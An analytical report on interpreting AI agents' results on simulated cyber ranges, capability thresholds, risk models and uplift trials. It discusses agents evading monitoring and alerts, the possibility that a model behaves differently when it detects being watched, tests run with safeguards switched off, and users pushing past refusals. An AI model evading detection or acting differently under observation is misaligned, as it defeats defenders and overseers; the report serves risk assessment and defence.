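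Weak protection raises the success rate, but how much this matters depends on the target. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that none of the exploited weaknesses were new. A weakly protected range is therefore a reasonable stand-in for some of the networks attackers are now breaching, though success on it is weak evidence about better-protected ones.

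The lack of defenders also raises the success rate. On The Last Ones, an agent can keep working until its tokens run out. In a company with a security team, someone may disconnect a machine or reset a password during the attack.

Success rates can also be much higher on a range where nobody responds to alerts. Suppose a successful attempt would set off 20 alerts on a monitored network, and defenders have a 5% chance of acting on each one and stopping the attempt. If the alerts are independent, the attempt has a 36% chance of getting through (0.95^20), so a 20% success rate on the undefended range falls to about 7%. Real alerts aren't independent, since a busy analyst may dismiss all 20, or one alert may lead the analyst to the other 19. Still, defenders who miss most alerts could greatly reduce the success rate of an agent that sets off many.

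The lack of a penalty for triggering alerts also makes it harder to judge how quiet an agent could be. If nothing in the instructions or the scoring discourages triggering alerts, the agent has no reason to avoid them. A noisy attempt at The Last Ones is therefore only weak evidence that the agent would be noisy in a test where an alert could end the attempt.

### Features that lower it

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI, in its technical report on Zero Energy, said a limited token budget and a simple scaffold can hold an agent back, and that a person steering the agent could improve the results.

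Most range tests run the agent without a human partner, who could notice that it was repeating steps without making progress or tell it which of several machines to focus on. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker on Zero Energy. This gap is important because a criminal group has no reason to let an agent fail when a short instruction would help.

An evaluator can't correct for these biases one at a time, because they affect each other. For example, a bigger budget lets an agent try more things, and on a monitored network each one might set off an alert. Suppose a larger budget raises the success rate on an undefended range from 20% to 30% but doubles the number of alerts in a successful attempt from 20 to 40. With the same 5% chance of a response to each alert, about 13% of those attempts would avoid a response. The success rate on the defended network would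 fall from about 7% to 4%.

### Decoys and monitoring in AgentCyberRange

*AgentCyberRange*, a June 2026 benchmark from Fudan University, includes some of the obstacles that AISI's early ranges lacked. Its eight ranges, which other researchers can download and run, contain 156 machines in total. Only 43 are part of an attack chain, and the other 113 are decoys that an agent has to recognise as a waste of time. Some ranges also have antivirus software or honeypots (fake targets meant to attract intruders and reveal their presence). A few have a simulated defender that watches for and reacts to suspicious activity, such as repeated failed logins.

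In the basic condition, each agent received only an entry address and tried to take over as many machines as it could within 500 steps and two hours. The researchers ran each condition three times. The score is the share of targets the agent took over, so it is closer to a step score than to a full-solve rate.

| Model | One attempt | Average of three | At least once in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
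| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.2% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 19.5% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.8% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.1% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 12.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

Results varied a lot from run to run. On a single attempt, Qwen 3.7 Max came second and Claude Opus 4.7 tied for fourth, but Opus came second on the average of three. Kimi 2.6's single attempt scored more than twice its average. Opus's figures are also based on fewer runs than the others, because the researchers excluded 12 trials in which it refused to continue. Results varied even more between ranges. The best agents took over nearly every machine in some and got no further than the entry point in others.

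The decoys worked as the builders intended. Agents spent many steps on machines that had no exploitable weakness, whereas an experienced tester would have decided early which machines to focus on. Agents also repeatedly triggered honeypots and left warnings in the logs. Either could have exposed the attack in a real company, but neither directly lowered an agent's score, because the scoring software checks only which machines the agent controlled.

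Automated blocking hindered agents less. When antivirus software removed a file an agent was relying on, the agent could often adapt and quickly regain its position. *AgentCyberRange* concludes that simple blocking of known threats is often not enough against AI agents. Together with the honeypot results, this suggests that a company gains more from people who respond to warnings than from software that blocks one file at a time.

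However, we can't tell from these runs how much a defender lowers the success rate, because the ranges with defences also differ from the others in size, layout and the skills they require. The time limit probably lowered the scores as well. GLM-5.1's attempts averaged 111 minutes, close to the two-hour maximum, so many probably ran out of time.

### Testing the same network with and without defenders

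*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) compared attacks on the same infrastructure with and without AI defenders, a design that can isolate the defenders' effect. The researchers first confirmed that their attacking agent could take over every machine on the undefended ranges. They then tested it against AI defenders using increasingly sophisticated strategies. Some scenarios were not public and came from a company that supplies ranges to military and government customers, which makes it less likely that a model had learned the solutions in training.

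Even in this design, ten attempts per condition could easily miss a large effect. If an agent solves a range in 2 of 10 attempts without defenders and 0 of 10 with them, Fisher's exact test gives a *p*-value of about 0.47. For 0 in 10 with defenders to be significantly different, the agent would have to solve the undefended range at least 5 times in 10. An evaluator who wants to measure the effect of a defence should therefore start with a range that the agent nearly always solves without defenders, so that the success rate has more room to fall.

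### Zero Energy

In April, AISI said it planned ranges with active monitoring, software that detects attacks on individual machines, and real-time incident response. Zero Energy, which AISI described in December 2026, delivers part of this plan. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure. SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture.

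The network has three separate parts, for corporate work, management and research. Its protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection, which is software that looks for and blocks attacks on individual machines. The agents were told to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part and received no further guidance.

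AISI planted no path to the objective, so the agents couldn't succeed by following clues the builders had left. AISI reports that both Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen on its earlier ranges. Solving Zero Energy is therefore better evidence that a model can cope with an unfamiliar network than solving The Last Ones is. However, AISI can't say precisely how much harder the new range is, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes.

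| Model | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve attempts took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage contrasted that time with the five months spent building the range. Thesis9 rightly objects that this compares making a test with passing it. A better comparison would be the time a human expert would need to solve the range. The fastest attempt is also a poor guide to the rest. The median attempt used 73.1 million tokens, took almost three times as long as the fastest, and cost more than three times as much.

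Under *AgentCyberRange*'s two-hour cap, GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored 0 in 12. Its attempts must have overlapped, because Constantin reports that AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November, and twelve attempts of 15.4 hours each would have taken more than a week run one at a time.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures make the other two results more convincing. OpenAI had released Sol only in July, and the model would probably have solved the range at least once if the range had an obvious accidental weakness. AISI cautions that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to last a lot longer.

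### The misconfiguration

A misconfigured router gave the models more access than AISI intended. They could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, though they still had no login credentials. AISI describes this as effectively a position of assumed compromise, meaning the test began as if an attacker already had a foothold.

The 12 in 12 result therefore supports the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra can start with limited access to a hardened company's network and gain control of its most sensitive part, but not the claim that it can break in from outside. GPT-5.6 Sol apparently had the same advantage and still failed, so the mistake alone didn't make the range easy.

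If an agent could get into Zero Energy from outside only 20% of the time, and always reached the objective from there, it would complete the whole attack in about 2 of 10 attempts. The 12 solves are compatible with that rate or with one close to 100%. The time and cost figures are too low for a complete intrusion because they leave out much of the work of getting in.

In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from attacks that start with an existing foothold. That would give separate estimates for breaking in and for moving around inside, which a single count for the whole attack can't provide.

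### No team responding

Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection but no security staff and no incident response by people or AI. AISI says it can't tell from the results whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm on a live network. The objective was also limited to gaining administrative control. That is a serious breach, but an attacker who wants to steal data or stop production must still do so before someone intervenes.

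The models can get past at least some automated protections, but nobody knows how often they would succeed against a team that responds. GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts were long enough that a team that discovered the intrusion and shut it out within five hours would have stopped all twelve of its solves. But many companies take much longer than that to notice an intruder, and a model might work differently if it detected that it was being watched.

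On Irregular's evasion challenges, GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Astra could solve the Zero Energy range. Astra doesn't seem to have solved the range by being better at avoiding detection, so a defended version might show a smaller gap between the two models.

Zero Energy would be a good range for such a test because its undefended success rate is high. If GPT-6.2 Astra's score fell from 12 in 12 to 7 in 12 after AISI added a response team, the drop would be statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.04).

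### Safeguards and other limits

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. The conclusion about the model's ability still holds, but the result doesn't mean that any member of the public can use the released model this way. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cyber requests and limits a more permissive version to approved security users, whom it monitors.

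The protection this offers may be temporary. Users can remove any safeguards from open models, and KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC, in response to the results, expects these models to reach comparable cyber ability during 2027.

Some of the defences on Zero Energy were weaker than they could have been. AISI turned off a set of Windows security features, including one that protects stored credentials, because they didn't work well with its virtual machine setup. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, so they were about two months behind when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Both weaknesses probably made the range easier than a fully protected network, although AISI's results don't show by how much. The result is more relevant to the many real companies that are also behind on updates, although the NCSC now wants organisations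 to update their internet-facing systems within hours.

The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services or real users. The models had less to search but also fewer possible routes through it, and there were no employees to deceive or to notice something odd. AISI notes that few company networks today have no cloud services. The result is therefore weak evidence about networks that rely on outside providers to manage user identities, and it isn't clear whether those would be harder or easier to attack.

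### What "hardened" means

AISI says its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached the company's "Critical" threshold, which concerns attacks on hardened targets. Yet Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". A difference between the tests may explain the apparent conflict. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite tests models on real products, while Zero Energy tests them on a whole network. A network's security also depends on how people have configured and connected its parts, so an attacker may get through even if no single product is easy to break.

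"Hardened" covers a wide range of defences. Zero Energy had many good protections and can fairly be called hardened compared with The Last Ones, but it was missing some updates and had nobody on duty. A bank with up-to-date systems and a team watching them around the clock would be a much harder target, and neither test included a network like that.

AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This is right for the models' abilities on the range, since they have solved it and might do more with a better scaffold or a human partner. But the findings don't establish a minimum success rate on other networks. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy every time, and it could still fail most of the time against a company with an alert security team.

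The NCSC warns against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. But it thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of UK company networks, particularly those that fall short of its basic security standards. It adds that defenders could probably detect such attacks. That seems a fair reading of the results, since the 23 solves were on one network that nobody was monitoring.

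## Judging risk from a 2 in 10 result

Suppose an agent fully solves The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, and reviewers confirm that both solves are genuine. One analyst concludes that the agent can attack company networks, because it has done so twice. Another calls it unreliable, because it failed eight times. A third asks what the previous model scored, since a rate that has risen from zero to 20% may keep rising. Each analyst has a particular kind of attacker in mind, so advice that suits one decision can be bad for another.

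### One success, eight failures and the trend

A single genuine success proves that an agent can do something, however often it fails. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that UK AISI and CAISI called Kimi K3 "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" after it succeeded in one of ten attempts. But an agent that usually fails is useful only to an attacker who loses little from each failure and either has many possible targets or can return to the same one. A criminal group working through a long list of weakly defended networks could tolerate failing on most of them. At a 2 in 10 success rate, a spy agency with a single chance to enter one ministry would have an 80% chance of failing.

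The spy agency has good reason to call the agent unreliable. Many observers had good reason to say the same of AI earlier in 2026, when TechInformed covered the International AI Safety Report in *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. Reliability also accounts for much of the difference between strong and weaker models. In Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Kimi K3 appears to trail the best closed models less in basic security knowledge than in sustaining long operations and recovering from setbacks.

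However, an agent that fails eight times out of ten can still be dangerous, because many criminals have more than one target, lose little when an attack fails, and can step in when the agent gets stuck. They can also use AI for part of an attack and do the rest themselves. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, told TechInformed that the lack of fully autonomous attacks "doesn't remove the risk", because attackers already use AI to find vulnerabilities and develop exploits.

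Much of this disagreement is about the cost of failure. If a success is worth *G* to an attacker, a failure loses them *L*, and each attempt costs *c* to run, their average gain per attempt is

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *c*

With a success rate *p* of 20%, the gain is positive only if *G* is greater than 4*L* + 5*c*. A criminal who loses nothing by failing and pays $85 per attempt needs a prize worth more than $425. A group that would lose secret access worth $1 million needs a prize worth more than $4 million. If the success rate rose to 60%, the group's minimum prize would fall to about $667,000, a sixth of what it was. The criminal's would fall to a third, so better reliability matters most to attackers with a lot to lose.

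Ten attempts leave even this calculation very uncertain. Ignoring running costs, the prize has to be worth about 39 times the loss from a failure at the lower end of the exact 95% interval for 2 in 10, but only 0.8 times at the upper end.

Looking at the trend partly avoids the argument about today's attackers. If reliability is rising quickly, the agent's successors will soon be reliable enough for attackers who can't use it now. On Irregular's suite of ten long scenarios, success rates rose so quickly that someone who dismissed the first few solves as flukes would have had only months to reconsider. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on the suite. By September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved six scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 27%, and GPT-6 Astra had solved nine, with an average of 59%.

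This argument assumes that attackers will get access to later models, and that defenders or governments need months to respond. It also requires good evidence of a trend. A rise from 0 in 10 to 2 in 10 could easily be luck, or the evaluator may have raised the token budget between the tests. When a company is deciding whether to release the model it has just tested, a steep trend is a reason to prepare for the next model, but it doesn't make the current one more capable.

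### Whether a model meets a capability threshold

A success rate alone may not show whether a model has crossed a developer's threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two levels of cyber ability, High and Critical, and ties them to the risk of severe harm. By its definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

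A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find previously unknown flaws and turn them into working exploits of every severity, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and "without human intervention". The second is that it can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies" for attacking "hardened targets" when given only a general goal. Neither condition includes a success rate. The table compares the conditions' main terms with a 2 in 10 result on The Last Ones.

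| Term | Do two solves in ten settle it? |
|---|---|
| "can" | Yes, for this range |
| "without human intervention" | Yes, if nobody helped the agent |
| "end-to-end" | Partly, because the agent starts inside the network |
| "novel" | No, because the builders planted the route |
| "hardened" | No, because the network is weakly defended |
| "many" | No, because it is one network |

The answer in every row would be the same for a score of 10 in 10. Better evidence requires harder and more varied targets. Zero Energy, which has stronger defences and no planted path, can settle more of the wording, but it is still a single network.

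Success rates matter more for the lower levels. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sorts cyber risk into three tiers, and the top tier uses the same wording as Critical. The middle tier covers models that remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks, including through "consistency in operations". An agent that fails eight times in ten may lack that consistency, at least if a person has to clean up after each failure. A 2 in 10 result could therefore count against placing the agent in the middle tier, even though two successes on a harder range could count towards placing it in the top tier.

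OpenAI's decision about Astra also depended on the standard of proof. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. Although it had not yet concluded that Astra met the threshold, it then paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements and began monitoring all agentic uses of Astra for risky actions.

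The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes this precautionary standard in general terms. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. It also notes that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but can't establish that it has.

Suppose a company set its threshold at a 50% success rate on a suitably hardened range, and the model scored 2 in 10. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%, so the company could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. If the threshold were 10% instead, the company could not confirm that the model had reached it. In both cases, the company would strengthen its safeguards if it had to rule out danger, but not if it waited for proof.

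On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the most direct evidence, which was a small number of individual successes. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. Human experts supervised for safety and checked the results but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a widely used browser and had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra adapted the attack to the public release in another 12 hours. It also produced a working attack on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

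When the wording is about what a model "can" do, these successes are more useful than a success rate on an easier target. They also show why expert checking matters, because without it the first browser attack would have been mistaken for a success against the real product. But a few successes can't show how often the model would succeed, and wording that says "many" requires evidence from more than a browser and an operating system.

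OpenAI's Sandbox Bench adds some breadth, with 22 software targets. All but one of its vulnerabilities were previously unknown. Astra succeeded on 10 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on 1, a difference that luck is unlikely to explain (*p* ≈ 0.004 by Fisher's test). However, neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest category of Irregular's tests on real products. Whether Astra can attack "many hardened" systems therefore depends partly on how difficult a target must be to count as hardened.

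Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is weaker evidence than it looks. In OpenAI's version of the test, the model gets full credit for a vulnerability if it gains the ability to run any code on the target in at least one of five attempts. It could therefore score 100% by succeeding only once in five attempts on every vulnerability. OpenAI also suspects that the model's training data included information about some of these vulnerabilities. In one task, the model failed with the assigned vulnerability, then recalled a different one and used that instead.

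OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but its Safety Advisory Group then makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, so no single score decides the outcome. Such a judgment seems unavoidable with wording this broad, although it makes the decision harder for outsiders to check. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that setting and evaluating such thresholds can be challenging, even though every member firm has published a framework that covers advanced cyber threats.

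### From benchmark scores to expected damage

A model that meets a threshold may still do little damage if few attackers use it. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that evaluators should study operational factors and impact as well as technical ability. It cites capabilities that attracted a lot of research but never became practical threats.

Quantitative risk models try to estimate the damage itself. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study led by the organisation SaferAI, calculates expected annual damage from one kind of attack as

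*N* × *A* × *P* × *D*

where *N* is the number of attackers, *A* is the number of attempts each makes per year, *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *D* is the damage from a success. Suppose 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is $50 million. If AI doubles the probability of success, and also brings the number of groups to 150 and attempts to 12, expected damage rises to $180 million. The better success rate alone would have raised it only to $100 million.

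The study breaks *P* down into the stages of an attack:

*P* = ∏ P(*s*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ₋₁, *B*)

Here *s*ᵢ is success at stage *i*, and *B* is the hardest benchmark task the AI model can complete. The researchers first used incident data, case studies and expert review to estimate each factor for attackers without useful AI. They then needed to know how the factors change as *B* rises, such as how much more often a criminal will get through a given stage with a model that can solve a certain Cybench puzzle.

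No data exist to answer such questions, so the study relies on expert judgement. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to consider ten factors at five levels of AI ability for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For each of the 50 combinations, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They discussed their answers in a workshop, then revised them. A computer simulation drew repeatedly from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of total damage.

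This took so much work that the researchers used human experts for only one of their nine scenarios. For the rest, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers. With the best AI of October 2025, expected damage was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. It was lower for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, which may partly reflect how the simulated experts stated their uncertainty.

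Both human and simulated experts assessed the small-company scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. As a result, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times larger. The human experts also disagreed with one another much more about quantities than about probabilities, perhaps because a probability cannot exceed 1. A range result can therefore resolve only part of the disagreement, because even a perfectly measured success rate helps estimate only *P*, and much of the disagreement is about *N*, *A* and *D*.

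The study also assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the model and leaves out most of the ways defenders might adapt. It recommends against using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems right. For now, the structure is more useful than the totals because it lets experts identify which factor they disagree about.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier pilot, used Cybench results to estimate the probability of success at only one step of an attack. Some researchers want to build on the newer, fuller structure. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes basing risk thresholds on Bayesian networks, which link the factors by conditional probabilities. Analysts could update their estimates as new test results or incidents came in. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warns that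 well-calibrated estimates are hard to get from experts. In SaferAI's study, one expert estimated a factor with AI assistance at a third of its baseline without AI.

A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* suspected that experts would estimate risk better if someone described the model and asked them directly for the annual risk, because they could then use everything they knew about it, not just its benchmark scores. The objection is reasonable, but SaferAI's study can't be used to test it because it has no record of real damage to compare with each method's estimates.

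GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* asks experts to estimate the likelihood and damage of attacks using worms, which are programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves. The experts considered a scenario in which frontier AI had enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop elite exploits. If this ability were widely available, a worm attack doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 would be about three times as likely, by their median estimate. Their median estimate of total annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. GovAI cautions that the sample was small and the underlying evidence fragmentary.

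OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the threshold for severe harm at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* uses $1 billion from a single incident. A $10 billion attack would fall below the first threshold but far above the second. Even with a precise damage estimate, people would therefore still have to decide how much damage is acceptable.

One strong range result also does not imply a catastrophe. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* considers an attack that causes $100 billion in damage. Such an attack would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week, which is roughly 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyber attack on a grid. GovAI found no single narrow technical bottleneck that an AI model could remove to make this possible.

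### Help for people and success without them

One way to learn about attackers is to give people an AI model and see how much it helps. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of this kind, which AISI commissioned from the research organisation RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted three chains of cyber challenges. Half had access to AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without AI.

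On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with a technical background. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. The gains in completion and speed were generally not statistically significant.

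These results are too imprecise to show that AI made no difference. If the trial had two skill groups of equal size, each comparison would have involved about 39 people with AI and 39 without. The margin of error on a difference between groups of that size can be as large as 22 percentage points, so a real gain of 18 points could easily fail to reach significance. Almost nobody completed the chain, so completion rates are also weak evidence about who benefits from help.

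AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave the novices some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. In SaferAI's terms, this kind of help could increase the number of attackers more than the success rate of existing ones.

Hack The Box, a company that runs security training and competitions, found almost the opposite pattern. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a contest with 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that didn't. With AI, elite teams' output was up to 4.1 times higher, while less-skilled teams did worse. The teams probably chose whether to use AI, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The studies also differ in what they measured and in the tools people had, so both findings could be correct.

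The amount by which AI improves people's results is called uplift:

uplift = P(success with AI) − P(success without AI)

The 20% in a 2 in 10 result is the success rate of an agent working alone, which is different from uplift, the increase in a person's success rate from using the agent. A novice who could never solve a range unaided, but can start the agent and wait, would gain an uplift of 20 percentage points. An expert who succeeds 60% of the time, and runs the agent separately as a second chance, would succeed 68% of the time (1 − 0.4 × 0.8), for an uplift of 8 points. An expert who works closely with the agent might gain far more. Uplift can also be large when the agent never succeeds alone, if it always fails at the same step and a person can get it past that step.

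RAND's participants also used models with safeguards on, whereas range tests often switch them off. Half of RAND's participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those refused needed three or more follow-ups. The same model could therefore show low uplift in RAND's trial and a high success rate on a range.

A few months later, RAND gave the same challenges to AI agents. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which used Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for running its models as agents. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people stepped in only when a process hung. Almost none of the participants in the earlier trial had completed the harder challenges, even with up to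 eight hours and the help of a chatbot.

The follow-up changed both the model and the way people used it, so it can't show which mattered more. In at least one case, an agent also saved time by building on another model's earlier attack. Still, the results were so different that the trial's small uplift is a poor guide to what novices can do now. Once an agent can complete a task alone, a novice only needs to know how to start it. Sperisen and colleagues add that defenders may also benefit from AI, a benefit that tests of attack alone don't measure.

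### Safeguards and restricted access

Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. OpenAI also commits to starting work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before making a formal decision. A 2 in 10 result on a hardened range is a useful early warning. Two genuine solves are enough reason to start that work, and the developer can run more attempts meanwhile.

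Waiting to add safeguards until the model succeeds more reliably would be riskier than adding them now. Many people can each use a public model many times, so an 80% failure rate offers little protection. A 2 in 10 result on The Last Ones alone would not justify stopping development, but it does seem to justify monitoring for misuse and limiting who can use the model for advanced cyber work.

Restricting a model's cyber abilities can make defenders' work harder. OpenAI initially planned to limit Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, then expand access for defensive work. It warned that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. If the evaluators have overestimated the model's abilities, defenders needlessly lose some of its benefit.

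The developer of a closed model can correct that mistake later by relaxing the rules, and can tighten them if misuse appears. A developer that publishes a model's weights has no such option, because it can't recall the copies. The same 2 in 10 result should therefore count for more in a decision to release weights than in a decision to offer access through a monitored service. The eight failures are a weak argument for publishing weights, since users can spend years improving the scaffold around the model.

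Restrictions on a closed model also achieve less once attackers can download an equally capable one. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. The change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

### How long defenders have

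In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tests, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar abilities without the safeguards.

If a closed model scores 2 in 10 on a range in January, this estimate suggests that an open-weight model could match it between May and August. August may be the better guess for a range, because the 4-month figure comes from AISI's narrow tasks. On the range The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost 7 months earlier. But AISI considers its range comparison weaker evidence because it has few ranges. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar gap on the research group Epoch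 AI's index of cyber ability.

AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would reproduce the large jumps that closed models had made in the spring. Open-weight models did so fairly quickly. In April, AISI reported the first full solve of The Last Ones, by a model that few people could use. Kimi K3 solved the same range in July, and AISI and CAISI expected its weights to be public by the end of that month.

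A second case involves a real 2 in 10, which Claude Mythos 5, a model from June 2026, scored on AISI's Doing Life range. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in October and had its weights released in November, scored 3 in 10. According to Data Governance Signal, the range has basic protections such as real-time antivirus, and Kimi K3.1 Pro also solved a harder version once. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks. Each successful attack cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

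About five months after Mythos 5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, a similar ability became available without Anthropic's access controls. This is the best argument for acting on a partial result, even when the model failed eight times and its developer controls access to it. The first attackers to benefit may not be customers of the company whose model the evaluators tested, and they may have better scaffolds by then.

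How urgently an organisation should act still depends on its own defences. A company whose network resembles The Last Ones should treat 2 in 10 as a reason to fix known weaknesses now. Attackers don't need a reliable agent, because they can try many such companies and need to succeed against only a few. A bank with a full-time security team has less to fear from the same result, but it should ask how its defences would cope with an agent that succeeds more often and costs less. An open-weight model could match today's frontier models within a year, so an annual review of those defences may not be frequent enough.
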